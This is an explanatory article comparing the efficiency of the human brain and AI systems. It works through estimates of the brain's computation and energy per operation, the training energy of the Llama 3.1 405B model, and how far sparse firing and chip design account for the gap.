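# Separating algorithm, hardware, priors and data in comparisons of brain and AI efficiency

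## What is being compared when brains and AI systems are called efficient?

Comparisons of efficiency between the human brain and artificial intelligence (AI) concern how much energy, computation or experience each needs to do similar work. They bear on practical questions, such as how much electricity AI will need, and on the more speculative question of how much better AI software could become on existing computers.

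In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person takes in about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood, while the leading AI models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He called the difference "close to a million fold" and took it as a sign that people learn in some way that current AI does not.

When asked about AI's electricity use, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied that a person also needs some 20 years of food "before you get smart". He said the fair comparison is between the energy a person uses to answer a question and the energy an already trained model uses to answer it, and that AI has "probably" caught up on that measure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*).

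The two claims are compatible because Patel counted the text a learner takes in, while Altman counted the energy a trained system uses to answer. A system could need an enormous amount of text to learn and still use little energy per answer.

### Achievements and costs

Efficiency is the ratio of what a system achieves to the amount of some resource it uses. People compare brains with AI on five resources: energy, measured in joules; operations, the individual arithmetic steps of a computation; samples, the examples or experiences a learner needs; parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned; and time. We can't say whether the brain is "more efficient" until we choose one of these resources.

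Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency*, on how close the brain comes to physical limits, uses a different unit for each kind of efficiency: operations per joule for energy, operations per cubic millimetre for space, delay for speed, and samples or bits of observation for learning. The results can differ widely. Cannell estimates that the brain's energy use is within about a factor of ten of the thermodynamic limit for a device of its size, but that the brain runs about a million times slower than a digital computer.

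Whether brains or AI systems come out as more efficient also depends on which achievement is compared. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, found that AI language models on ordinary data-centre chips use less energy per word than a person does, but that people acquire their abilities using far less energy than it takes to train a large model.

The choice matters even among AI systems. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports tests of language models that anyone can download. Among those that scored above 80% on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, one correct answer took between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours, a 33-fold range (a watt-hour is 3,600 joules). Counting the tokens each model generated would have been a poor substitute for measuring the energy, because ranking the models by that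 count puts 18–24% of pairs in the wrong order.

### Algorithm, hardware, priors and data

When one system beats another on any of these ratios, the reason may lie in its algorithm, its hardware, its priors or its data.

An algorithm is a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. For a learner, the most important algorithm is the one that turns experience into lasting changes that improve later performance. Hardware is the physical machinery that carries out the algorithm, such as the chips, memory and cables in a data centre, or the neurons and the connections between them (synapses) in a brain. An AI model can run on more than one kind of chip, so researchers can keep the model fixed and change the hardware. The tests of downloadable models did this on six platforms, and the same setup used between 0.5 and 2.2 times as much energy when it moved from one to another. Most of the 33-fold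 range must therefore come from the models. Nobody can run the brain's algorithm on a different machine, so it is much harder to separate algorithm from hardware in humans.

Priors are everything a learner brings to a task before seeing its data, including built-in structure, innate drives and earlier learning. Data are the examples or experiences it then learns from. The boundary between them depends on the task. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, an example Patel also uses. If the task is driving, those 20 hours are the data, and the teenager's sixteen years of seeing, moving and judging distances are part of the priors. But if the task is everything a person learns from birth, those sixteen years are data too, and the only priors are what evolution supplied.

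Algorithm and prior are also hard to separate. Some image-recognition networks have a layout based on the assumption that neighbouring points belong together. That layout is both part of the algorithm and a prior about images.

### Training and running a neural network

Most of the AI systems in these comparisons are neural networks, programs made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes a new number on. The weights and a smaller group of other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. Writers often compare a parameter to a synapse, since each sets how strongly one unit affects another. The comparison is loose because a synapse also has chemistry and timing that a single number doesn't represent.

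A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), written for Congress by a US commission on relations with China, gives the example of "unbelievable" split into "un", "believe" and "able".

Training sets the parameters, which usually start as random numbers. The network predicts the next token in a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The first stage, pretraining, uses a broad collection of text that includes a significant share of what is on the internet. Later stages train the model on narrower material, for instance to follow instructions or to solve problems with answers that a computer can check. When the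 trained model is run, which is called inference, the parameters stay fixed and the model produces its answer one token at a time.

Training an AI model takes far more computation than using it to produce one reply. Computation is usually measured in FLOP, arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and its speed in FLOP/s, or FLOP per second. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts the training of a leading language model at around 10^26 FLOP and a chatbot's reply at around 10^14, a trillionfold difference. Olin-Ammentorp points out that the brain doesn't separate training from running. A person can use new information immediately and keeps learning while working.

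### From data to energy

Two multiplications connect the costs:

energy = operations × energy per operation, or *E* = *C* × *e*

operations = data items × operations per item, or *C* = *D* × *k*

Together they give *E* = *D* × *k* × *e*. *D* counts distinct items, such as tokens of text, and *k* covers everything the system does with each item, including going over it again. For a given level of capability, a small *D* means high sample efficiency and a small *C* means high compute efficiency. The last factor, *e*, depends on the hardware and how fully it is used.

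The number of parameters enters through *k*. A standard network performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token, so running it takes about two operations per parameter per token. Training takes about six, because the program also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. A model with a trillion parameters that trains once through 17 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26 FLOP, which is the size of training run that Ostrovsky describes. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for them only the active parameters count.)

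The energy per operation varies with how a chip is used. A chip uses energy to fetch parameters from memory as well as to do arithmetic, and if it handles requests from many users together (batching), one fetch serves all of them. In the data that Olin-Ammentorp reviews, the same chip running the same model uses much more energy per token when it handles few requests at a time.

We can learn little from a system's total energy use alone. For example, suppose two systems, A and B, learn the same task and reach the same score.

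| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Data items (*D*) | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Operations per item (*k*) | 2,000 | 100 |
| Total operations (*C*) | 2 million | 10 million |
| Energy per operation (*e*) | 5 nanojoules | 1 nanojoule |
| Total energy (*E*) | 0.01 joules | 0.01 joules |

A and B use the same total energy. A learns from a hundredth of the data but performs twenty times as many operations on each item, so it performs a fifth as many operations overall. Its hardware uses five times as much energy per operation. In orders of magnitude (factors of ten), A's advantage of 2 on data is cancelled by its disadvantages of 1.3 on operations per item and 0.7 on energy per operation. Running A's algorithm on B's hardware would reduce its energy use to 0.002 joules.

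The table has no row for priors, though they may explain much of the difference between A and B. Perhaps A needs only 1,000 items because it already knew most of what B had to learn. If so, that earlier learning also used energy, which the 0.01 joules doesn't include.

### The question of software headroom

Much of the interest in these comparisons comes from wanting to know how much AI could improve without changes in hardware. This room for improvement, called software headroom, is how much less computation could reach the same capability, or how much more capability the same computation could produce.

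*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), which models what might happen once AI automates AI research, uses "software" broadly to mean every source of progress other than additional computation. This includes better training data, better algorithms and better ways of using a model after training. In terms of the accounting, *e* stays fixed and the question is how far *C* can fall without reducing capability.

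*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures past progress by tracking the fall over time in the training computation needed for a fixed level of capability and, separately, the rise in capability among models trained with similar amounts of computation. A single pair of models can show both changes. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and it does better on a range of tests, including one of PhD-level science questions.

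The speed of this progress is uncertain, and one number may not be enough to describe it. Estimates of the yearly reduction in the computation needed for a given capability run from 3-fold to 60-fold, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributed 88% of the efficiency gains in language models between 2017 and 2023, measured in orders of magnitude, to the move from an older kind of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between model size and amount of data. Both changes reduce computation by a larger factor in large training runs than in small ones. If that is right, an improvement that cuts computation a hundredfold in a giant training run might save very little on a desktop computer, and any statement about headroom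 should specify the scale at which it applies.

A yearly rate also doesn't show how far the progress can go. Some researchers estimate this using the brain as a reference point. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, for example, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) tentatively suggest about 13 orders of magnitude.

A method can need less data without needing less computation. If it learned from a tenth of the data but performed a hundred times as many operations on each item, it would be ten times as sample-efficient but take ten times as long to train on the same hardware. Patel's gap is in *D*, so it could indicate a large software headroom or almost none, depending on how *k* changes when *D* shrinks.

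People who compare the efficiency of brains and AI systems often conflate different quantities. Some count only the words a child hears or reads as the child's data and leave out other sensory input. Some treat abilities that evolution supplied as if the person had learned them. Others compare the resources used to train a model with those a person uses to answer one question, or the resources used over a person's whole upbringing with those a chatbot uses for one reply. Many treat the brain's power consumption, about 20 watts, as a measure of how much computation it does.

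## How much computation does the brain do?

An engineer can calculate a chip's speed in FLOP/s by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by how often each one operates. This method doesn't work for a brain, because neurons exchange electrical pulses and chemicals and don't add or multiply decimal numbers. A FLOP/s figure for the brain is therefore an estimate of the arithmetic needed to reproduce what the brain does, and it depends on which aspects must be reproduced.

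Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform, given the right software. He compares this to working out how many bricks it would take to build a bridge that does the same job as a steel one. No number of bricks is equivalent to the steel bridge, but you could find a number that would be enough, though a better design might need far fewer. His figures are likewise estimates of what would be enough to run the software. They exclude the resources needed to create it, which might be enormous. Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher, consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods.

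### Counting signals at synapses

The method Carlsmith trusts most adds up the operations a computer would need to imitate the brain's signalling. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, along a fibre that branches to thousands of other neurons. When a spike reaches a synapse, it usually releases chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The cost of imitating this is:

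synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike = FLOP/s

low end: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13

high end: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17

The synapse count comes from about 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. The firing rate is harder to estimate, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Many earlier estimates assumed rates around 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith instead relies mainly on energy budgets. One of these, calculated by Peter Lennie in 2003, put the average rate in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at 0.16 spikes per second. Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

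One FLOP per spike is enough if the model only needs to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. The higher figure of 100 allows for a model that also tracks how each spike's effect rises and fades, which one researcher estimated at 40 FLOP.

The computer also has to calculate when each neuron fires. Simple models need roughly 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, and a classic model that tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane needs about a million. Carlsmith uses a range of 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron, which for 10^11 neurons again gives a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He expects learning to fit within the same range, partly because many of the changes are slow, but he considers it a significant source of uncertainty.

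These estimates assume that a synapse requires no computation while no spike is arriving. A program that updated every synapse every millisecond would make 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, each of which might take several operations.

### Estimates from vision, physics and communication

Another method takes a task computers can already do and scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter account of the same work, starts with an image-recognition network that uses 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images per second, roughly a person's pace. He then supposes that fully matching human recognition would take 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that the brain devotes 0.01% to 0.1% of its capacity to the task. Dividing 10^12 by those fractions gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls both guesses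 "very made-up", and varying them widens the range to 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

Estimates based on the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, vary even more. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina's job is to detect edges and motion, which gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain. Estimates based on neural networks that predict how the retina's output cells fire range from 10^16 to 10^20. The results differ partly because they rest on different definitions of the retina's job, and for most of the brain nobody knows what the job is.

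Physics gives something closer to an upper limit. According to Landauer's principle, erasing a bit always releases a minimum amount of heat. An ideal computer running on the brain's power of about 20 watts could therefore perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s, or about 10^19 if it used the multiplication circuits in today's chips. This limit isn't strict, because a computer could in theory do a great deal of computation while erasing very few bits.

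The last method estimates the brain's computation from its communication. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, treated the brain as a network and counted each spike that crosses a synapse as one step along a link. That gave between 0.18 × 10^14 and 6.4 × 10^14 steps per second. Supercomputers can perform about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each step per second of capacity, and the same ratio would put the brain between 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But the ratio reflects how engineers build supercomputers, and the step count uses the same synapse counts and firing rates as Carlsmith's main method, so the estimate isn't an independent check. The AI researcher Paul Christiano compared the brain's communication capacity with that of a single data-centre chip from 2017 and estimated 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

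Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required.

### From a rate to a lifetime

Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain at Carlsmith's central figure gets through

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

by the age of 30. Choosing 20 years instead would change the result by less than a factor of two. The choice of rate matters far more.

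| Estimate | FLOP/s | FLOP over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Signals at synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 | 10^22 to 10^26 |
| Image recognition, scaled up | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | 10^22 to 3 × 10^26 |
| Retina, scaled up | 10^12 to 10^20 | 10^21 to 10^29 |
| Communication | 10^14 or less, to 3 × 10^17 | 10^23 or less, to 3 × 10^26 |
| Carlsmith's central judgement | 10^15 | 10^24 |

### The case for a lower figure

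Others besides Christiano also suggest that the brain does 10^14 FLOP/s or less. One reason for such a low estimate is that the low end of Carlsmith's inputs looks more realistic than the high end. Grace's synapse count is 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14, well short of 10^15, and Lennie's energy calculation suggests a firing rate near 0.1 spikes per second. Multiplying the two gives a few times 10^13 spikes arriving at synapses each second. If each needs about one operation, the total is below 10^14 FLOP/s.

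Another reason is that a program need not imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few steps, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes far more work for the same answer. Carlsmith mentions a neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions. Researchers think electrical processes in its branches and cell body multiply and take logarithms, which a computer could do directly.

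But only someone who knows what the neurons are computing can make this saving. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had yet built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and that computing power didn't seem to be the main obstacle.

Learning could also require more computation than the low estimates include. Suppose the chemistry governing each synapse involves ten interacting quantities that a computer has to update 100 times per second. That would take at least 1,000 FLOP/s per synapse, or 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain, even if most synapses were silent.

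### Computation inside a single neuron

The main argument for a much higher figure is that a neuron may do more than add up its inputs. Signals arrive on its dendrites, branches that can combine them in complicated ways before they reach the cell body. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained artificial networks to copy a detailed computer model of one large cortical neuron. They needed a seven-layer network to predict the model neuron's output accurately. When they removed one type of receptor from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

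*In the Spotlight*, a Hebrew University account of the work, equates one cortical neuron with 600 to 900 of the simple units in ordinary neural networks. Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network used to model one neuron needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Modeling 10^11 neurons this way would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times his central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s.

The size of a network that copies a neuron is only an upper limit on the size needed, and later work has lowered that limit. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that the original network, which has 9.2 million parameters, does nearly as well with four layers as with seven. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a model with built-in features of real neurons, such as slowly fading memory, that used a few thousand parameters to match spike timing in the same kind of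 cell to the millisecond. If the operations fell in proportion to the parameters, the estimate for the whole brain would drop to around 10^18 FLOP/s.

Another argument is that the tree shape of dendrites limits how much computation they add. Suppose a simple neuron adds 1,000 inputs at one FLOP each and then applies one non-linear step (a step that does more than add) that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own non-linear step, raises the total only to 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, they can't have more of these steps than inputs. The argument is weaker if a computer has to recalculate every branch each millisecond, since most synapses receive no spike in that time.

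How much computation the brain does is still unsettled. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* found that models of human neurons are harder for artificial networks to copy than models of rat neurons, so estimates from rats may be too low for people. However, all these experiments measure how hard it is to copy a computer model of a neuron, not how much of that complexity a living brain uses. A hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work, even though, as Carlsmith notes, predicting one takes a supercomputer. Beniaguev and his co-authors proposed testing neurons more directly by training a single one to do something useful, such as recognising handwritten digits.

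### Synapses and parameters

If each synapse counts as one parameter, a brain with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses looks 100 to 1,000 times as large as an AI model with a trillion parameters, but a synapse and a parameter don't hold the same amount of information. Computers commonly store a parameter in 16 bits, while the estimates Carlsmith cites for one synapse range from a fraction of a bit to 4.7 bits or more.

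The brain may also need more synapses than an artificial network needs parameters to store the same knowledge, because the network can reuse its parameters. An image-recognition network, for example, can use one small set of parameters to find edges everywhere in a picture. The visual cortex handles each part of the scene with different tissue, so it probably needs a separate set of synapses for each part. If the brain needs one piece of knowledge in a thousand different calculations, it may have to store that knowledge in a thousand places.

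The amount a person has learned could be far smaller than the number of synapses suggests. Someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would end up with about 8 × 10^10 bits, or 10 gigabytes. Spread over 10^14 synapses, that is less than a thousandth of a bit each. People who find this plausible point out that language models fit more facts than anyone knows into perhaps 100 gigabytes. Others reply that a person may know a great deal that such models don't, and that spare capacity could be useful for learning even if it never fills up. Neither side has directly measured how much a brain stores.

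### Memory, traffic and sparse activity

FLOP/s may also be the wrong unit for deciding which computer could do a brain's work. Carlsmith assumes the computer has enough memory, and fast enough connections, to keep its arithmetic units busy. In practice, memory or connection speed is often the first limit a computer reaches. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of its synapses, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

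Sparse activity and sparse connections make the mismatch worse. At any moment most synapses are silent, and most pairs of neurons have no connection, whereas graphics chips reach their advertised speeds on dense grids of numbers in which every entry is used. Suppose a chip stores ten entries for every real synapse, nine of them zeros, and updates them all 100 times per second. For 10^14 synapses, it would perform 10^17 updates per second to reproduce perhaps 10^13 spikes. Moving the data is also a problem, because a high-end gaming card reads about 10^12 bytes per second from its memory. Even if it could hold 10^14 one-byte synapse strengths, it would need 100 seconds to read them once.

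Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) found in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that memory and the links between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than arithmetic does. Every two years, the peak arithmetic speed of hardware has tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and link speed 1.4-fold. Programs that compute only when a spike arrives can cut the arithmetic by a few orders of magnitude, but few software tools support them, and the advantage shrinks when many neurons fire at once.

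### Estimates since 2025

Newer estimates haven't narrowed the range. Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements of brain emulation "radically uncertain" and repeat a 2008 range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s. Emulation is a stricter goal than Carlsmith's because it means reproducing the brain's internal workings as well as its abilities. Zanichelli and colleagues' own calculations suggest that two simplified versions of a human brain, neither able to form new long-term memories, would fit within the arithmetic capacity of the largest AI clusters, which can in theory exceed 10^20 FLOP/s.

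*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates the brain's computation at 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The estimate uses 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per spike and a neuron's maximum firing rate of 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second. At an average of one spike per second, the same method would give about 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s, close to Carlsmith's figure.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which expresses the world's computing capacity in "brain-equivalents", sets one brain-equivalent at 10^16 FLOP/s and calls the unit a "deliberately rough yardstick". *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from Carlsmith's 10^15, raises it to the equivalent of about 3 × 10^16, and allows for an error of two orders of magnitude either way. Because *GATE*'s figure builds on Carlsmith's estimate, it isn't independent evidence for that estimate.

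### What this does to comparisons with AI

This uncertainty carries over to any estimate of how much more computation AI uses than the brain. If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, the 10^26 FLOP used to train a leading language model is 100 times the computation a brain does in 30 years. At 10^13 FLOP/s it is 10,000 times as much, and at 10^17 FLOP/s the two are equal. If modeling every neuron really required the seven-layer network, the brain would have done 20,000 times as much computation as the training run.

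## Does the brain's low energy use show that its algorithms are better?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a large AI data centre draws tens of megawatts or more. Some researchers take this difference as a sign that brains and AI systems compute in different ways. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues do so in *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), a commentary on whether language models can teach linguists anything.

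Their main argument is that people have a mental system for language that builds nested structures of meaning, while a language model works out probabilities for flat strings of words. They say infants can build such structures without relevant input, while models need enormous amounts of training. They write that the contrast is "aptly illustrated by the differences in energy use". Their example is the AI company xAI, which reportedly needs 70 megawatts to run 100,000 graphics chips (GPUs) in Memphis. The brain uses 20 watts, and only some of that goes to language.

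Bolhuis and colleagues use the energy figures as an illustration. They also cite experiments in which language models handled English text about as well backwards as forwards, and brain-imaging experiments in which people responded differently to rules that no human language uses. If those results hold up, they suggest that brains and models process language differently, regardless of how much energy each uses.

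The brain's low energy use doesn't by itself show that its algorithms are better. xAI's data centre draws 3.5 million times as much power as the brain, but each GPU draws only 700 watts, as much as 35 brains. Most of the ratio comes from the number of GPUs, which depends on how much work xAI wants done at once. It would be more useful to compare the total energy that a brain and an AI system use to complete the same task.

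### Splitting one energy gap into its factors

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, makes a good test case because Meta published both the amount of computation and the chip time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) puts the training at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives the same answer: 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a specification page that also covers the 405B model, lists 30.84 million hours on H100 GPUs with a power rating of 700 watts. The energy is therefore:

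30.84 × 10^6 hours × 700 watts = 21.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 7.8 × 10^13 joules

Dividing this by the number of operations gives about 2 picojoules per FLOP (a picojoule, or pJ, is a trillionth of a joule).

A brain that runs at 20 watts for 10^9 seconds, or about 30 years, uses 2 × 10^10 joules, which is 5.6 megawatt-hours. Training Llama used about 3,900 times as much energy.

That ratio is the product of two others:

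energy ratio = ratio of operations × ratio of energy per operation

We know both the number of operations and the energy per operation for Llama, but only the total energy for the brain, so we have to assume how many operations the brain performs. The table uses the central estimate of 10^24 FLOP over 30 years, along with a low and a high estimate.

| Brain's operations over 30 years | Brain's energy per FLOP | Llama's operations ÷ brain's | Llama's energy per FLOP ÷ brain's | Energy ratio |
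|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2 pJ | 3,800 | 1 | 3,900 |
| 10^24 | 0.02 pJ | 38 | 100 | 3,900 |
| 10^26 | 0.0002 pJ | 0.4 | 10,000 | 3,900 |

If the brain performs 10^22 operations, it uses as much energy per operation as Meta's chips did, and the whole energy gap comes from the number of operations. Someone who accepted that estimate might conclude that the brain's algorithms are thousands of times more efficient. If the brain performs 10^26 operations, Llama needed fewer than a person does, and the brain uses less energy only because each of its operations uses so little.

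We can't use the energy figures to determine which estimate is right. Nobody has measured the brain's energy per FLOP, so we calculate it by dividing the brain's energy by an assumed number of operations. That number then cancels out when we multiply the two ratios.

The brain's power use is also a poor guide to how hard it is working. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* that the brain's energy use varies little across different kinds of activity. They suggest that the brain needs little energy to deal with its surroundings because it makes good use of background processes like those that run at rest.

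For two AI models, we can properly separate the number of operations from the energy used per operation. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters whose training took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and an estimated 5 GWh, or 2.7 pJ per FLOP. Llama's training used 4.3 times as much energy because it took 5.6 times as many operations at about three-quarters of the energy per operation. The energy figure for Apertus is also an estimate, based on the assumption that each chip module draws 560 watts. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) uses the same method for the model's successor.

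Even a reliable count of operations doesn't show which algorithm is better. Apertus took fewer operations than Llama mainly because it has about a sixth as many parameters, and the two models don't have the same abilities. Llama's abilities also differ from a person's, since it can write in more languages than most people but can't do many things that a 30-year-old can. To compare algorithms, we would need systems that reach the same capability from the same starting point.

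### How exact is the 3,900-fold ratio?

For its energy figure, Meta assumed that every GPU drew its full 700 watts throughout training. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the power of the GPUs that trained Olmo 3, a family of open models. Their totals for pretraining the larger model work out to about 650 watts per GPU, so Meta's assumption is probably close.

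A data centre also has to power its other equipment and cooling. Morrison and colleagues estimate that the whole facility uses 2.09 times as much energy as the GPUs alone. The same multiplier would raise Llama's training energy to 45 GWh, or about 8,100 times the brain's. But if we include the cooling system, we should arguably include the body that feeds and cools the brain. Olin-Ammentorp uses a figure of 100 watts for the whole body, which would bring the ratio down to about 1,600.

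The ratio also leaves out failed runs and experiments. The final training runs for Olmo 3 accounted for only 18% of its GPU hours, excluding hours spent generating synthetic data.

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) puts the energy used to train a leading language model at around 50 GWh and contrasts it with the brain's 20 watts. The first figure is an amount of energy and the second is a rate, so comparing them requires a length of time. Training the model would take about 9,500 times the energy a brain uses in 30 years.

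The ratio for a single training run varies about fivefold depending on these choices. The split between operations and energy per operation is far more uncertain, varying by a factor of 10,000.

### Why an operation costs the brain so little

NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. At 700 watts, that is 0.71 pJ and 0.35 pJ per operation. Llama's training averaged 2 pJ, partly because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data or each other. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which describes software for modelling AI computing systems, cites Meta's report that Llama's training reached 38–43% of the chips' peak speed. The totals for the whole run work out to about 35%, perhaps because the GPU hours include interruptions.

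Olin-Ammentorp estimates a comparable figure for the brain by counting one operation each time a spike reaches a synapse. If neurons average 0.7 spikes per second and the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, it performs 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule, so each takes about 0.03 to 0.3 pJ. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey he used are less efficient than even the lower estimate. Some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approach or exceed it, and he thinks the gap could disappear within a decade.

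But an operation at a synapse isn't necessarily equivalent to one FLOP. If it is equivalent to one multiplication and one addition, which are two FLOP, the brain's energy per FLOP is half as large. If imitating it takes 100 FLOP, as in Carlsmith's high estimate, the energy per FLOP is a hundredth as large.

Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, say that we may not know the brain's exact efficiency until researchers define a biological equivalent of the FLOP. They also cite a calculation that imitating the human brain on computers would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. A figure this large depends on counting much of the brain's biology as computation.

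Biologists and engineers can explain much of the brain's low energy use. One reason is that its neurons rarely fire. According to The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, neurons use most of their energy to produce spikes. At Olin-Ammentorp's average rate, a typical neuron receives about 4,200 signals per second but fires only once every 1.4 seconds. A standard language model, by contrast, uses all its parameters for every token.

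Whether sparse firing is an advantage of the brain's hardware or its algorithm depends on what we count as an operation. If we count one operation per millisecond for each of 10^14 synapses, the brain performs 10^17 operations per second at 0.0002 pJ each, and its hardware looks extraordinarily efficient. If we count only the spikes that arrive, it performs 7 × 10^13 operations per second at about 0.3 pJ each. The brain's activity is the same under both counts, but under the second, its low energy use comes mostly from skipping unnecessary work.

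The brain also uses less energy because it stores information where it uses it. A synapse both stores its strength and applies it, so only the spikes have to travel. A GPU keeps most of a model's parameters in separate memory and moves them to its arithmetic units, and Zador and colleagues say that moving the data takes far more energy than the arithmetic. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of main memory but only 50 megabytes in its largest on-chip store. A model with 10 billion 8-bit parameters takes up 10 gigabytes, so at most 0.5% of it fits in that store.

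GPUs compensate through batching. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token for a batch of *b* inputs as:

energy per token = *m* + *k*/*b*

Here *k* is the energy needed to load the parameters and *m* is the energy needed to process each token. If *k* is 100 times *m*, each token takes 101*m* when the chip handles one input at a time, but only 2*m* when it handles 100 at once. The brain works efficiently without this batching. If each synapse stores 4.7 bits, the brain's synapses can also hold 59 to 590 terabytes, while the largest memory among the 170 AI chips is 288 gigabytes.

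The brain also tolerates errors. As many as 90% of the spikes that reach a synapse fail to release any chemical signal, according to The Transmitter. A single wrong bit can crash a digital computer, so chips use a lot of energy to keep zeros and ones distinct. Unreliable synapses also make it harder to count the brain's operations. If failed signals don't count, the brain might perform only a tenth as many operations as the spike count suggests, and the estimated energy per operation would be ten times higher.

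Wiring affects how energy use grows with network size. Chiel and colleagues reproduce an analysis in which the energy use of flat, densely connected chips rises with the square of the number of neurons, while the brain's rises in proportion to the number. With ten times as many neurons, the chip would need 100 times as much energy and the brain ten times.

### When a saving depends on both the algorithm and the chip

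A serious objection to our analysis so far is that energy per operation depends on the algorithm as well as on the hardware and how fully it is used. Chiel and colleagues say that sparse computation and communication by spikes would bring "minimal benefit" on GPUs, because GPUs weren't designed for them.

Suppose a dense algorithm performs 1,000 operations, while a sparse one gets the same result with ten operations scattered unpredictably through the network. In this example, a GPU uses 1 pJ per dense operation but 50 pJ per sparse one, because it must fetch scattered parameters. An event-driven chip, which computes only when a signal arrives, uses 5 pJ per operation for either algorithm.

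| | GPU | Event-driven chip |
|---|---|---|
| Dense algorithm | 1,000 pJ | 5,000 pJ |
| Sparse algorithm | 500 pJ | 50 pJ |

Changing only the algorithm halves the energy, while changing only the chip multiplies it by five. Changing both cuts it by a factor of 20. That saving can't be meaningfully divided between the algorithm and the chip, because neither change achieves it alone.

The example also suggests that today's AI runs so well on GPUs because researchers keep the methods that work on the machines they have. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls this the "hardware lottery". The brain's algorithms and transformers might each be a poor fit for the other's hardware.

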